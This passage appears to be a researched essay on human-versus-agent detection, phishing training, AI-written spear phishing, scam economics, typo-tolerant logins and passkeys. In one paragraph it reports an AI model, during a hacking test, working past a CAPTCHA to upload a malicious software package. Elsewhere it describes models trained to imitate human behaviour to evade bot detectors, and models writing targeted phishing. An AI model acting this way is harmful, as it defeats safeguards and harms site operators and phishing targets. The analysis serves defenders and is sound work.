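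The researchers then trained a classifier to tell people from agents on each of the 13 tasks where the two groups had performed equally well. Given only the results, it ranked a random person as more human than a random agent 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Given details of how each participant had worked, it did so 88 per cent of the time. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spreads, those rates correspond to d′ values of about 0.2 and 1.7. Even with the higher value, a threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores would misjudge about one in five people and one in five agents on a single task.

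The equal accuracy on CAPTCHAs warrants some caution, because the same three models almost never solved Google's spread-out images in tests reported by Agrawal, a co-author of the study. The laboratory puzzles may have been easier, and separate software did the clicking after the model chose its answer. Three of the four researchers, including Agrawal, work for a bot-detection company.

A second study, *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), compared how seven commercial and open-source agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts on a specially built website. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the students and from one another. The study's classifier detected all seven agents, but it had been trained on those same agents. The detection system from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, detected only one. Wang and colleagues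 warn that future agents may behave more like people. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) found no documented test of mouse or keystroke detection on real bot traffic.

### How long a process signal lasts

An attacker who knows that a website measures click patterns can train a program to imitate them. Rmus and colleagues tested this kind of imitation on three psychology tasks presented as text, such as choosing cards from risky and safe decks. Their detector classified at most 20 per cent of runs by ordinary commercial models as human. After training on people's individual choices, models passed as human in 42 per cent of runs on average. When models were also trained to match the exact features the detector measured, they passed in 66 per cent of runs, and the largest of them passed in 90.5 per cent.

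The imitation did not carry over well. The average fell from 66 to 39 per cent when the detector switched to features that the models had not trained on, and to 20 per cent on a different task. A signal may therefore last until attackers work out what the detector measures, and a defender who keeps changing the features or the task can recover some of it. The experiment measured how much training weakens a signal, but not how long an attacker would take, and nobody yet knows whether the same figures would hold for CAPTCHAs.

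Changing the test may not delay attackers for long. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, points to a simulation of a year-long contest in which a website changed its images every month to defeat a particular solver. The solver recovered every time. Each new version of the test must also remain easy for people, and checking that takes time and money every month.

### Puzzles built to defeat agents

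Liu and colleagues' Next-Gen CAPTCHAs return to checking the user's answer, with 27 new kinds of puzzle aimed at agents' current weaknesses. Some require the user to combine clues from a moving image, keep track of something no longer on screen or place a piece precisely. People solved 98.8 per cent of the puzzles, in 31 seconds on average, while the best agent, which used GPT-5.2, solved 5.9 per cent. These rates give a d′ of about 3.8, more than twice that for Open CaptchaWorld.

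Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30 per cent of a pilot set and people solved more than 90 per cent. This is a sensible way to build a CAPTCHA, but it guarantees a large gap with the models of that moment and doesn't show how long the gap will last. According to the project's website, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on only 135 of the 519 puzzles because of the cost, so GPT-5.2's score of 5.9 per cent means it solved eight puzzles.

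The agents also had no special training for these puzzles. In CaptchaArena, training on 12,000 examples raised a small model's score on other puzzles from 11.4 to 70.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues can generate nearly all their puzzles automatically, complete with answers, so a website would have an endless supply, but anyone else who obtained the generator could use it to make training examples. Even without such training, an agent that passes 5.9 per cent of the time would have a 46 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries.

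### Tests that only raise the cost

Defenders reply that a CAPTCHA can be useful without stopping every program. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original premise as economic, with a task that should take a person little effort but be expensive for anyone who has to do it thousands of times. *Why we use CAPTCHAs* (Ullrich, 2026) draws on experience at SANS, a security training organisation, to argue similarly that a good CAPTCHA takes more effort to get past than the data behind it is worth.

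Ullrich had put Cloudflare's Turnstile on some of the organisation's pages a few months earlier. Only one of about 300 requests in his log passed, and he concluded that 99.7 per cent came from bots, which assumes that every failure was a bot. He had already found that some failures were people who clicked "submit" on the login form before the test had finished, and he fixed the problem by disabling the button until it had. He has received few other complaints, but people who gave up may never have written to him. Judging by the log, a simple test can turn away a great deal of indiscriminate automated traffic, but we can't tell from it what would happen if a capable adversary particularly wanted something on those pages.

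An attacker can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues compare the businesses that sell this service to sweatshops. Motoyama and colleagues, who studied the market in 2010, argued for judging a CAPTCHA by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects. Paid solving works however large the gap in ability between people and programs, because a person solves the puzzle.

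Paid human solvers limit how much a harder puzzle can cost an attacker. GPT-5.2 cost about $6 per Next-Gen puzzle and usually failed, so each success cost roughly $100. Liu and colleagues call such attacks "financially ruinous", but their figures for Gemini 3 Flash come to about 39 cents per success. If a solving service pays workers $2 an hour and each puzzle takes 31 seconds, a solution costs less than 2 cents in wages. That would still deter a spammer who earns half a cent from each fake account, but not a thief who expects to make $50. A legitimate user who values her time at $20 an hour loses about 17 cents' worth on the same puzzle, ten times what the worker is paid to solve it.

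A CAPTCHA can sometimes greatly slow down an advanced agent too. During a test of its hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to register an account with PyPI, a public index of software, to upload a malicious package. *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a 1,022-page transcript in which the CAPTCHA took up hundreds of pages. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the model going over the same images and doubting its own conclusions until the challenge expired. The model eventually uploaded the package.

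### Legitimate users who fail the test

Average pass rates do not show that some people cannot attempt a task at all. A blind person cannot solve a picture puzzle at any level of difficulty, so adjusting the threshold does not help. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled people more, and suggest offering alternatives for different users. But an alternative can be slower. Bursztein and colleagues, whose work Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues review, found that audio CAPTCHAs took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for distorted text. Alternatives can also help attackers, because a program that fails the picture puzzle can request the audio one.

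In the study of online workers, solving time also rose with age, by an average of 0.09 seconds per year, so a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. Much of the other evidence on human performance comes from narrow groups. The campus study and FP-Agent mostly observed students, and CaptchaArena's human score comes from two people.

Checking behaviour could cause more false rejections. Someone who navigates by keyboard may never move the mouse, and someone who uses a password manager may fill in a form without typing. A detector trained on data from 56 undergraduates with ordinary equipment might mistake either person for a program.

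Some legitimate users are now AI agents. Someone may ask an agent to book a flight, and the airline's website may require the agent to prove that it is a person. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) argues that bot detection has long assumed that all traffic is either human or bot, and that agents need their own category. Zhang and colleagues point out that one failed CAPTCHA can stop an agent's entire task. Developers therefore have an honest reason to train agents to pass CAPTCHAs, but attackers can use the same ability.

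Even a perfect test of humanity would turn away a customer's agent and admit a worker at a CAPTCHA-solving service. FP-Agent can recognise which agent is visiting, but not whether its user wants to buy one concert ticket or resell 500. An agent can identify itself with a cryptographic signature, which is a credential, like a login, but Wang and colleagues note that signing is voluntary. Malicious operators can leave their agents unsigned, and many harmless operators may so far have done the same.

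## How phishing exploits the user's own judgement

A CAPTCHA or login page controls whether a careless user gets in, but in phishing the careless user has to judge whether a message is safe. For example, an employee reads a message about a new holiday policy and decides whether to click the link.

A user can't protect herself by distrusting everything. Suppose she receives 5,000 genuine requests a year and five forged ones, and misjudges 15.9 per cent of each, the same error rate as the login system with its threshold halfway between the two groups. She will stop about four of the forgeries, but she will also ignore nearly 800 genuine requests. To do her job she has to accept more of the genuine requests, which means accepting more of the forged ones too.

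### What training achieved in a hospital

Many employers try to improve their employees' judgement by sending them fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake, a method called embedded training. The US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations run these exercises monthly.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. The hospital sent 19,789 doctors, nurses, office workers and other staff one simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023, and counted a click on the link as a failure. It divided the staff into five groups of roughly 3,950. The control group saw only an error page after clicking. Each of the other four groups saw either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions,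 in a general version or one adapted to the email they had clicked on.

The phishing emails came in ten versions, and the version affected how many people fell for them far more than training did. A notice about resetting an Outlook password was clicked on by 1.8 per cent of recipients, while 30.8 per cent clicked on one about vacation policy. On average, trained staff fell for the emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

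| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

An employer without a control group could easily misread such figures. If it sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June, clicks would fall by more than 90% even if nobody had learned anything.

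In the first month 9.7 per cent of the hospital's staff clicked on a fake email, and by the eighth month 56 per cent had done so at least once. The click rate averaged about 12.7 per cent over all the emails. If everyone had been equally likely to click each time, about 66 per cent would have clicked at least once, rather than 56 per cent, and 1 per cent at least four times, rather than 3.5 per cent. Some people were therefore more susceptible than others, but the clicks did not come from a small group whom the hospital could have picked out and retrained, since hundreds of people avoided seven fake emails and clicked on the eighth.

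A difference of 1.7 points matters even less to an attacker who needs only one person to click. If 50 employees receive an email with a 10 per cent click rate and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5 per cent. Lowering the click rate to 8.3 per cent reduces that chance to 98.7 per cent. A click does not always give the attacker what he wants, however, and Ho and colleagues did not measure whether people would have entered their passwords after clicking.

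The training had a weak effect partly because few people took it in. Only people who clicked saw it, and in a typical month about nine in ten did not click. Depending on the type of training, between 37 and 51 per cent of sessions recorded no time on the page, although script-blocking software may account for some of these. More than three-quarters of sessions lasted under a minute, and people completed the training in only 24 per cent of sessions.

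People who completed an interactive training session had 19 per cent lower odds of failing a later test than people who received the same kind of training but did not finish it. The exercise may have taught them something, or people who finish security exercises may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues point out that people who finished a static page did no better than those who did not, although they too had chosen to finish, which suggests that the interactive training helped. But finishing a static page takes little more than a click, while the interactive version requires answering every question, so it may select more conscientious people. An employer would have to get a random half of its staff to complete the exercise to settle the matter.

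Every hospital employee also had to take a general security course once a year. People who had taken it in the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue. No group skipped the course altogether, so the comparison shows only that any benefit did not depend on how recently people had taken it.

### Why training can backfire

An earlier trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), found that embedded training made employees more likely to fall for phishing emails. The partner company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months, and half of the employees were taken to a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, compared with 2,155.

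One possible reason is that employees may have felt less need to avoid mistakes because they believed the company would catch them. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the respondents who remembered the training page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, so this is weak evidence. But the researchers interviewed 25 employees for a later study, and some had mistaken the tests for real attacks and the training page for a sign that the IT department had stopped one.

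That later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), investigated which part of the exercise changes behaviour. The company sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees. Some who failed saw the usual training page. Others received only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received no follow-up.

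Among employees who failed at least one test, 7.9 per cent of the control group (ten people) went on to fail all three, compared with 0.7 per cent of those who saw the training page (one person) and 1.5 per cent of those who received the warning email (two people). With so few people, the exact percentages mean little. Still, the warning email, which contained no lesson about phishing, worked about as well as the training and did better at preventing repeated clicks. Lain and colleagues concluded that people benefit from the reminder and gain little from the content, which few of them read.

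The company also promised some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a fake email, but the reward made no observable difference. Compulsory training did not seem to help the people who had failed twice, either. These results make sense if the problem is attention and not knowledge, since a hurried person who already knows the advice gains little from hearing it again.

The three trials suggest that embedded training has a small effect at best and can be harmful if people misunderstand it. They measured clicks in large organisations over weeks to 15 months. Other kinds of teaching, such as individual sessions with an instructor, might work better.

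### How one report can protect many people

In their 2021 trial, Lain and colleagues also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10 per cent of the reports of a fake email arrived within five minutes of its delivery, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if a campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, very probably at least one of them within five minutes. The IT department could then stop the campaign before most people had opened the message.

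Only 68 per cent of the reports were accurate, but the mistakes created little extra work. More than 21,000 people had the reporting button, and an automatic filter rechecked each email they reported, leaving the IT staff about one and a half emails a day to examine. Reporting gives an unsure employee an alternative to trusting a message or ignoring it. It also makes mass phishing easier to detect, because each extra recipient is another person who might report it. This protection is weakest against an email written for one person, who may be the only one to see it.

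### Convincing messages at low cost

Attackers once had to choose between quality and quantity, because a message that referred to the recipient's actual work was more persuasive than a mass mailing, but somebody had to research and write it. Language models have removed most of that labour.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, December 2024) reported an early experiment on 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails. In the control group, 12 per cent clicked on the link in an ordinary scam email. Among those who received emails written by human experts, 54 per cent clicked, the same rate as for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. When a person helped the system, the figure was 56 per cent.

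The rise from 12 to 54 per cent reflects better-targeted messages, since the human experts achieved it too. The AI system made it possible to produce such messages without the experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 73 per cent, and the experiment could not establish that the AI system's messages were as good as the experts'. People who have signed up for marketing emails may also click more readily than busy hospital workers. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for attackers with a large audience.

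Language models can also help defenders. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But with so few legitimate emails tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15 per cent. At that rate, the employee with 5,000 genuine requests a year would lose 750 of them.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) tested whether readers find AI-written phishing emails suspicious. The researchers used language models to write the emails from people's public Instagram posts, for less than one cent each. Seventy participants each rated three phishing emails and two harmless ones for suspiciousness on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI-written emails scored 2.75, and real phishing emails scored 4.44. Participants who read the AI-written emails gave the harmless ones 3.11, so on average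 they found the harmless emails slightly more suspicious than the phishing.

The comparison probably makes the AI-written messages look more convincing than they are. The real phishing emails came from a database of reported attacks, so somebody had already noticed them. The harmless emails came from the archives of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and old office messages between strangers can seem odd. The participants were also reading emails meant for other people, with the links removed, and nobody measured clicks. On the other hand, the models included GPT-4 and others of its generation, which are much weaker than those available in late 2026. The study gives good reason to stop relying on clumsy writing as a sign of fraud, but it does not show how many targets would fall for the messages.

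### How attackers choose their victims

Emails that offer a share of a secret Nigerian fortune are so notorious that most people laugh at them. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) argues that their absurdity can help the scammer. He also has a classification problem, because he wants to spend his time only on people who will eventually pay.

In Herley's model, victim density, d, is the share of the population that would yield a profit if attacked. Each successful attack brings a net gain, G, and each unsuccessful one costs C. If the scammer attacks all N people, his expected profit is N[dG − (1 − d)C]. This is positive only if:

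d > C / (G + C)

If one person in 100 is a viable victim, attacking everyone is profitable only if a success earns more than 99 times what a failure costs. If failures cost nothing, attacking everyone is profitable as long as there are any victims. Spammers are roughly in this position.

When attacking everyone is unprofitable, the scammer has to select targets from imperfect clues, so he faces an ROC curve, as a login system does. In one of Herley's examples, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, and the scammer can tell a random viable victim from a random non-viable person 90 per cent of the time. If one person in ten is viable, he makes the most money by attacking 82 per cent of the viable victims. If only one in 100 is viable, he makes the most by attacking 34 per cent of them. A tenfold drop in the density of viable victims therefore cuts the number he attacks by a factor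 of 24. Many viable victims escape because the scammer can't find them cheaply enough among everyone else.

Sending the first email takes a scammer almost no effort, but he then has to correspond with each person who replies. He wastes time on those who show interest and then back out. A ridiculous story in the first email discourages most of these people from replying, so those who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

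Suppose a scammer spends $50 handling each reply and collects $1,000 from each victim. A plausible story draws 1,000 replies, 20 of them from people who will pay, so he collects $20,000 but spends $50,000, a loss of $30,000. An absurd story draws only 50 replies and half as many victims, but he collects $10,000 and spends $2,500, a profit of $7,500.

Herley's model shows that an absurd story can be profitable, but not that scammers mention Nigeria for that reason. He found that 51 per cent of the emails on a website that catalogues such scams named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34 per cent named other West African countries. But Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may copy a format that once worked for friends and relatives. A scammer in Nigeria can also produce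 local documents or a fake official more easily than he could in Romania. Rarer emails with other stories might even earn more.

Cheap AI changes the calculation whichever explanation is right. If a language model can handle each reply for $1, the plausible story in the example earns $19,000 and the absurd one $9,950. The scammer no longer needs to put off sceptical people, because answering them costs little, and a more believable story brings in more victims.

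The same thing happens in Herley's example with one viable victim in 100. If the cost of an attempt falls by 90 per cent and the takings from each victim stay the same, the best strategy again reaches 82 per cent of viable victims instead of 34 per cent, and 18 per cent of everyone else instead of 1.3 per cent. A larger number of vulnerable people lose money, and far more people who would never have paid have to deal with a convincing fraud.

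Some costs will be harder to reduce. Herley points out that a thief with stolen banking passwords still has to recruit people to move the money. He also suggests that defenders could reduce victim density by adding plausible targets who never pay, much as volunteers now keep scammers talking to waste their time. That defence is much less effective when the scammer's side of the conversation costs almost nothing.

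### When ignoring a warning makes sense

Warnings on suspicious emails worked much better than training in Lain and colleagues' 2021 trial. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times. A group of about the same size that saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, and another that saw a detailed warning clicked 1,289 times. The difference between the short and detailed warnings was not statistically significant, so explaining why an email looked suspicious added little.

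But the company put these warnings only on its own fake phishing emails, so every warning was correct. A real filter would also mark some genuine messages. If it marked 90 per cent of phishing and 2 per cent of legitimate email, the employee with 5,000 genuine requests and five forged ones a year would see about 100 false warnings and four or five correct ones. After a few months she might start to ignore them all, as Axelsson expected of security officers who see mostly false alarms.

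Lain and colleagues acknowledge that frequent warnings can lose some of their effect as users get used to them, which is known as warning fatigue. Their trial could not measure how quickly false alarms would weaken the effect, and an employer would need to know this before relying on warnings. Permission prompts in AI agents carry a similar risk of fatigue.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. Following the advice takes every user some effort every day, but it can prevent only the harm suffered by the few who would become victims. He imagined an attack that hits 1 per cent of users a year and takes up ten hours of each victim's time. Averaged over all users, that is 0.98 seconds per person per day. Any daily precaution that takes each user longer than that wastes more time than the attack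 does, even if it works perfectly.

Herley estimated that if users spent one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, their time would be worth about 100 times as much as all phishing losses. Browsers also warned people about faulty certificates, the digital files used to verify a website's identity. As far as he could determine, every such warning that users saw was a false alarm, so people who had learned from experience to click through them had drawn the right conclusion.

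His figures date from a time when banks absorbed most losses from online fraud. The guarantees he cites cover transfers the customer did not authorise, so they do little for someone who has sent money to a scammer himself. The argument is also weaker inside an organisation, where an employee who clicks a phishing link may lose nothing while her employer loses a great deal. A precaution that wastes a hospital employee's time may still be worthwhile for the hospital and its patients. In 2023 American healthcare organisations reported more than 725 large data breaches, covering over 133 million health records, although not all of them began with phishing.

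Even so, the hospital has to count its employees' time. If each of its 19,789 staff spent one minute a day checking emails over 250 working days, they would spend about 82,000 hours a year, or the work of some 40 people. Ho and colleagues suggest that technical protection may be a better use of money than more training. A password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website works however convincing the imitation is, and passkeys also tie a login to the genuine site. Neither would stop an accountant from paying a forged invoice, because that attack doesn't require a password.

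## How logins forgive mistakes and still stop attackers

An ordinary password check rejects an owner who has left caps lock on, and accepts anyone who types the right password, including a thief who collected it on a phishing page. A designer can reduce wrongful rejections by forgiving slips when doing so hardly ever helps an attacker, and reduce wrongful acceptances by asking for something the attacker is unlikely to have.

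### Forgiving typing errors

Chatterjee, Athalye and colleagues (2016), in *pASSWORD tYPOS and How to Correct Them Securely*, paid 4,362 online workers to copy out passwords so they could see which typing mistakes are common. The passwords came from a list of 32 million leaked from the website RockYou. The workers mistyped 4.5 per cent of about 97,600 entries. Simple rules could have corrected about a fifth of the errors, for instance by switching the case of every letter when someone had left caps lock on.

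The researchers then tried their rules at Dropbox, a file-storage service with hundreds of millions of customers. For 24 hours, whenever a password failed, Dropbox's server undid each common typo in turn and checked the result. It counted the matches but still refused the login. Three typos caused about 9 per cent of failed logins: a first letter in the wrong case, an extra character at the end, and caps lock. In a second 24-hour test, 3 per cent of users who tried to log in failed even though correcting one of these typos would have let them in.

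Dropbox responded by adding a caps lock warning to its login page, which cut caps lock errors by about 75 per cent in early results. The warning doesn't help attackers, because the password check is unchanged. By 2011, Facebook had gone further and accepted passwords with the first letter, or every letter, in the wrong case. Some journalists and security specialists criticised this, apparently assuming that accepting three versions of a password makes a site three times as easy to break into.

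A website normally stores a hash of each password, a scrambled form that is impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the server hashes what they typed and compares the two. If the hashes differ, a typo-tolerant server undoes each typo it tolerates, one at a time, and compares again. The stored hashes do not change, so this doesn't help someone who steals the database. It might help someone guessing through the login page, because each guess now tests several passwords.

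How much an attacker gains when a site forgives wrong capitals depends on how many people use the passwords that one guess then covers. Suppose 5 per cent of users have chosen "password", the most common choice, and 1 per cent have chosen "Password". An attacker with one guess at a random account has at best a 5 per cent chance. If the site lets one guess match either version, his chance rises to 6 per cent. Now suppose the site forgives capitals only for two rare passwords that differ in nothing else, each chosen by 0.4 per cent of users. A guess that covers both succeeds 0.8 per cent of the time, so the attacker still does better to try "password", and his best chance stays at 5 per cent.

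Chatterjee and colleagues generalised this reasoning in their free corrections theorem. Rank the passwords from most to least common as w₁, w₂ and so on, and let p(w) be the share of users who have chosen w. Against an exact check, an attacker with q guesses does best by trying the q most common passwords. His chance of success is then λ = p(w₁) + … + p(w_q). The theorem states that for any list of typos, and any q smaller than the number of passwords in use, some typo-tolerant check holds the best attack with q guesses to exactly the same λ. For each string that a user types, the server may test a set of passwords, B, as long as:

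p(B) ≤ p(w_q), or B contains only one password

Under this condition, a guess that covers several passwords is no more likely to succeed than a guess at the q-th most common password alone, so the attacker can do no better than try the q most common passwords one by one. Where the condition leaves a choice, the server picks the set that admits the most genuine typos. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that no other check using the same corrections can admit more genuine typos without helping the attacker.

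The condition becomes stricter as the attacker gets more guesses. If the site allows ten, and 0.5 per cent of users have the tenth most common password, the two rare passwords above no longer meet it. The attacker could replace his tenth guess with one that covers both, which would add 0.3 percentage points to his overall chance of success. A site that cuts off guessing early can therefore safely forgive more typos.

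The theorem also requires the site to know exactly how common every password is, and no real site does. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore simulated cruder checks on leaked password lists, and gave the attacker perfect knowledge of each list. On passwords from Myspace, an attacker with ten guesses got into 0.79 per cent of accounts when the site corrected nothing, and 0.96 per cent when it always corrected the three typos. When the site refused to correct an entry into any of RockYou's 1,000 most popular passwords, the attacker got into 0.85 per cent. In the worst result, correcting five typos raised the success rate of an attacker with 1,000 guesses from 9.5 to 12.5 per cent. The simulated attacker chose his guesses one at a time, so a perfectly planned attack might do somewhat better.

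Most of the risk came from dropping an extra final character, because people often turn one popular password into another by adding a character, as with "password" and "password1". Correcting capitalization alone raised the attacker's success rate within ten guesses on the Myspace list by only 0.03 points.

These corrections offer a much better trade-off than a lower threshold, which in the earlier example admitted similar extra shares of legitimate users and attackers. The three corrections would have admitted an extra 3 per cent of Dropbox's users in a day, and they raised attackers' success rate by 0.17 percentage points in the Myspace simulation. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different populations. The theory also assumes that every password is drawn from the same list, but an attacker may have a particular person's old password from another breach. If she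 has changed it only by capitalising the first letter, the correction lets the attacker in.

A login that accepts only a fixed list of typos doesn't help people who make other mistakes, such as swapping two letters. In *The TypTop System*, Chatterjee, Woodage and colleagues (2017) designed a login that learns each user's own typos from recent failed attempts. It encrypts the attempts it stores. Their experiments with online workers suggested that 45 per cent of users would benefit. Someone who stole the data would still have to find the real password by brute force.

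### Asking for more evidence

Correcting typos makes no difference to a thief who has the exact password. To stop him, a service can ask for a second proof of identity, but asking at every login annoys legitimate users. Google and other large providers therefore score each login on signals such as location, device and network, and present a login challenge only when something looks unusual. This lets them check a doubtful login further instead of having to accept or reject it outright.

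*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined how Google's challenges performed against more than 350,000 hijacking attempts in 2018. Automated bots made 300,000 of the attempts, phishers made about 51,000, and targeted attackers, who had singled out particular victims, made 453. For comparison, the study also examined 1.2 million challenges shown to legitimate users. The table gives the results for challenges that Google used at login.

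| Challenge | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped | Users who passed, familiar device | Users who passed, new device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "yes" on a phone prompt | 99% | 90% | 35% | 38% |
| Code sent by text message | 96% | 76% | 45% | 62% |
| Code from the phone's settings | 100% | too few | 13% | 9% |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 92% | too few | 22% | 5% |
| Security question | 93% | too few | 37% | 48% |
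| Name the backup email address | 68% | 79% | 48% | 66% |
| Code sent to any phone | 45% | too few | 43% | 42% |
| Name the registered phone number | 26% | 50% | 64% | 65% |
| Name the place of the last login | 10% | too few | 62% | 77% |

The challenges were easier than the pass rates of 13 to 64 per cent on familiar devices suggest. Google would not normally have challenged these users, and the experiment let them skip the challenge after five seconds and still reach their accounts. Of those who answered, 93 per cent tapped the right button on the prompt and 98 per cent typed the right code from the text message. Those who gave no answer skipped the challenge or gave up, in many cases perhaps because they did not have the phone with them. People who had chosen two-factor authentication, which routinely asks for a second proof of identity, passed the text-message challenge 82 per cent of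 the time.

Questions that owners can easily answer are often easy for phishers too, because a fake login page can ask the victim for the same facts. On new devices, 65 per cent of users gave their registered phone number correctly, but so did 74 per cent of phishers. When asked for the place of the last login, 77 per cent of users and 90 per cent of phishers answered correctly. These rates give d′ values of about −0.3 and −0.5, so a correct answer was slight evidence that the person was an attacker. Security questions worked much better. Phishers who answered them were wrong 78 per cent of the time, which Doerfler and colleagues think is because the victims could not remember their own answers when the fake page asked.

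The share of attacks stopped is a poor guide by itself. Codes sent to a backup email address stopped 92 per cent of phishers but let in only 5 per cent of users on new devices. Text messages stopped slightly more phishers and let in 62 per cent of users, for a d′ of about 2.1. The comparison isn't perfect, because Google gave each account the strongest challenge its owner seemed able to pass, so the challenges were tested on different groups of victims. A few of the people counted as users on new devices may also have been hijackers.

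A text message and a phone prompt both test whether someone has the phone, but a phisher can persuade the victim to pass on a texted code. The prompt shows the login's location and type of device, so the owner may notice that something is wrong. Clearer text messages can also help. In an experiment by Siadati and colleagues, cited by Doerfler and colleagues, half the participants handed over a texted code, compared with 8 per cent when the message carried a better warning.

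Targeted attackers also tried repeatedly. Those who succeeded had faced between one and nine challenges, and those who failed had faced up to 12. If each try were independent, an attacker with a 24 per cent chance of beating a text-message challenge would have a 75 per cent chance of beating at least one in five tries. For phone prompts, a 10 per cent chance would rise to 41 per cent over the same number of tries.

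Legitimate users gained more from trying again. Only 47.8 per cent of challenged logins succeeded in the same session, but 97.3 per cent of users got into their accounts within a week, slightly more than the 95.8 per cent for logins that asked only for a password. Many probably went back to a familiar laptop or home network, which an attacker in another country cannot easily do. Waiting up to a week is still a problem for users who need access urgently, such as someone who needs a boarding pass the same day.

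Overall, Google's system blocked 99.99 per cent of bot attacks and 92 per cent of phishing attacks. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and the data are eight years old. Some of the bots may only have been checking whether stolen passwords worked. If so, the study understates what bots could do if they tried to get past the system.

### How a passkey works

A text-message code protects a user only if she types it into the right website. A passkey is a sign-in credential that removes this decision from her. A program called a credential manager, usually the one built into her phone or computer, creates and stores it, as the NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains. Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, describe the exchange with the website, which works like this:

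1. When she sets up the passkey, her device creates a pair of keys for that website's address. The website receives the public key, and the private key stays in the credential manager.
2. When she returns to sign in, the website sends her browser a fresh random value, also known as a challenge.
3. The browser tells the credential manager the address of the page that is asking.
4. If the credential manager holds a passkey for that address, she unlocks it with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN, and it uses the private key to sign the challenge.
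5. The website checks the signature with the public key and lets her in.

Suppose a user follows a link to g00gle.com, spelled with zeros, and does not notice. The browser reports the actual address, the credential manager has no passkey for it, and the device does not sign. She cannot read the private key out to a caller either, because she never sees it. An attacker cannot reuse an intercepted signature for a later login, because each login uses a different random value. Someone who breaks into the website finds only public keys.

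PGP relied on similar pairs of keys, and most participants in Whitten and Tygar's test chose the wrong key. With a passkey, the software chooses the key and the user only has to unlock her phone. Whitehouse, C and L, three officials at the NCSC, report in *Passkeys* (2025) that signing in to Microsoft's services is also quicker, taking 8 seconds on average with a passkey and 69 seconds with a password and a second factor. The passkey therefore reduces both errors.

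### How widely people use them

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, collected figures in 2025 from companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and PayPal. According to its *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025*, 93 per cent of accounts could use a passkey but only 36 per cent had one, and 26 per cent of sign-ins used one.

Passkey use has since grown. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports that 5 billion passkeys are in use. In its survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, 75 per cent had enabled a passkey on at least one account, and 49 per cent used passkeys most of the time or whenever possible. The survey covered people who regularly log in to online services, so it left out many of the people who have the most trouble logging in.

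The same report includes a survey of 1,400 managers at organisations with at least 500 employees. Sixty-eight per cent of the organisations had deployed passkeys for their staff or were deploying or testing them, but 57 per cent said that employees still mostly signed in with a method that a phisher could defeat. Among those that had begun a rollout, only 32 per cent reported fewer phishing incidents, perhaps partly because the old methods were still available. Bhardwaj and Sastry searched the 100,000 most popular websites for passkey support and likewise found that major services mostly keep passwords alongside passkeys.

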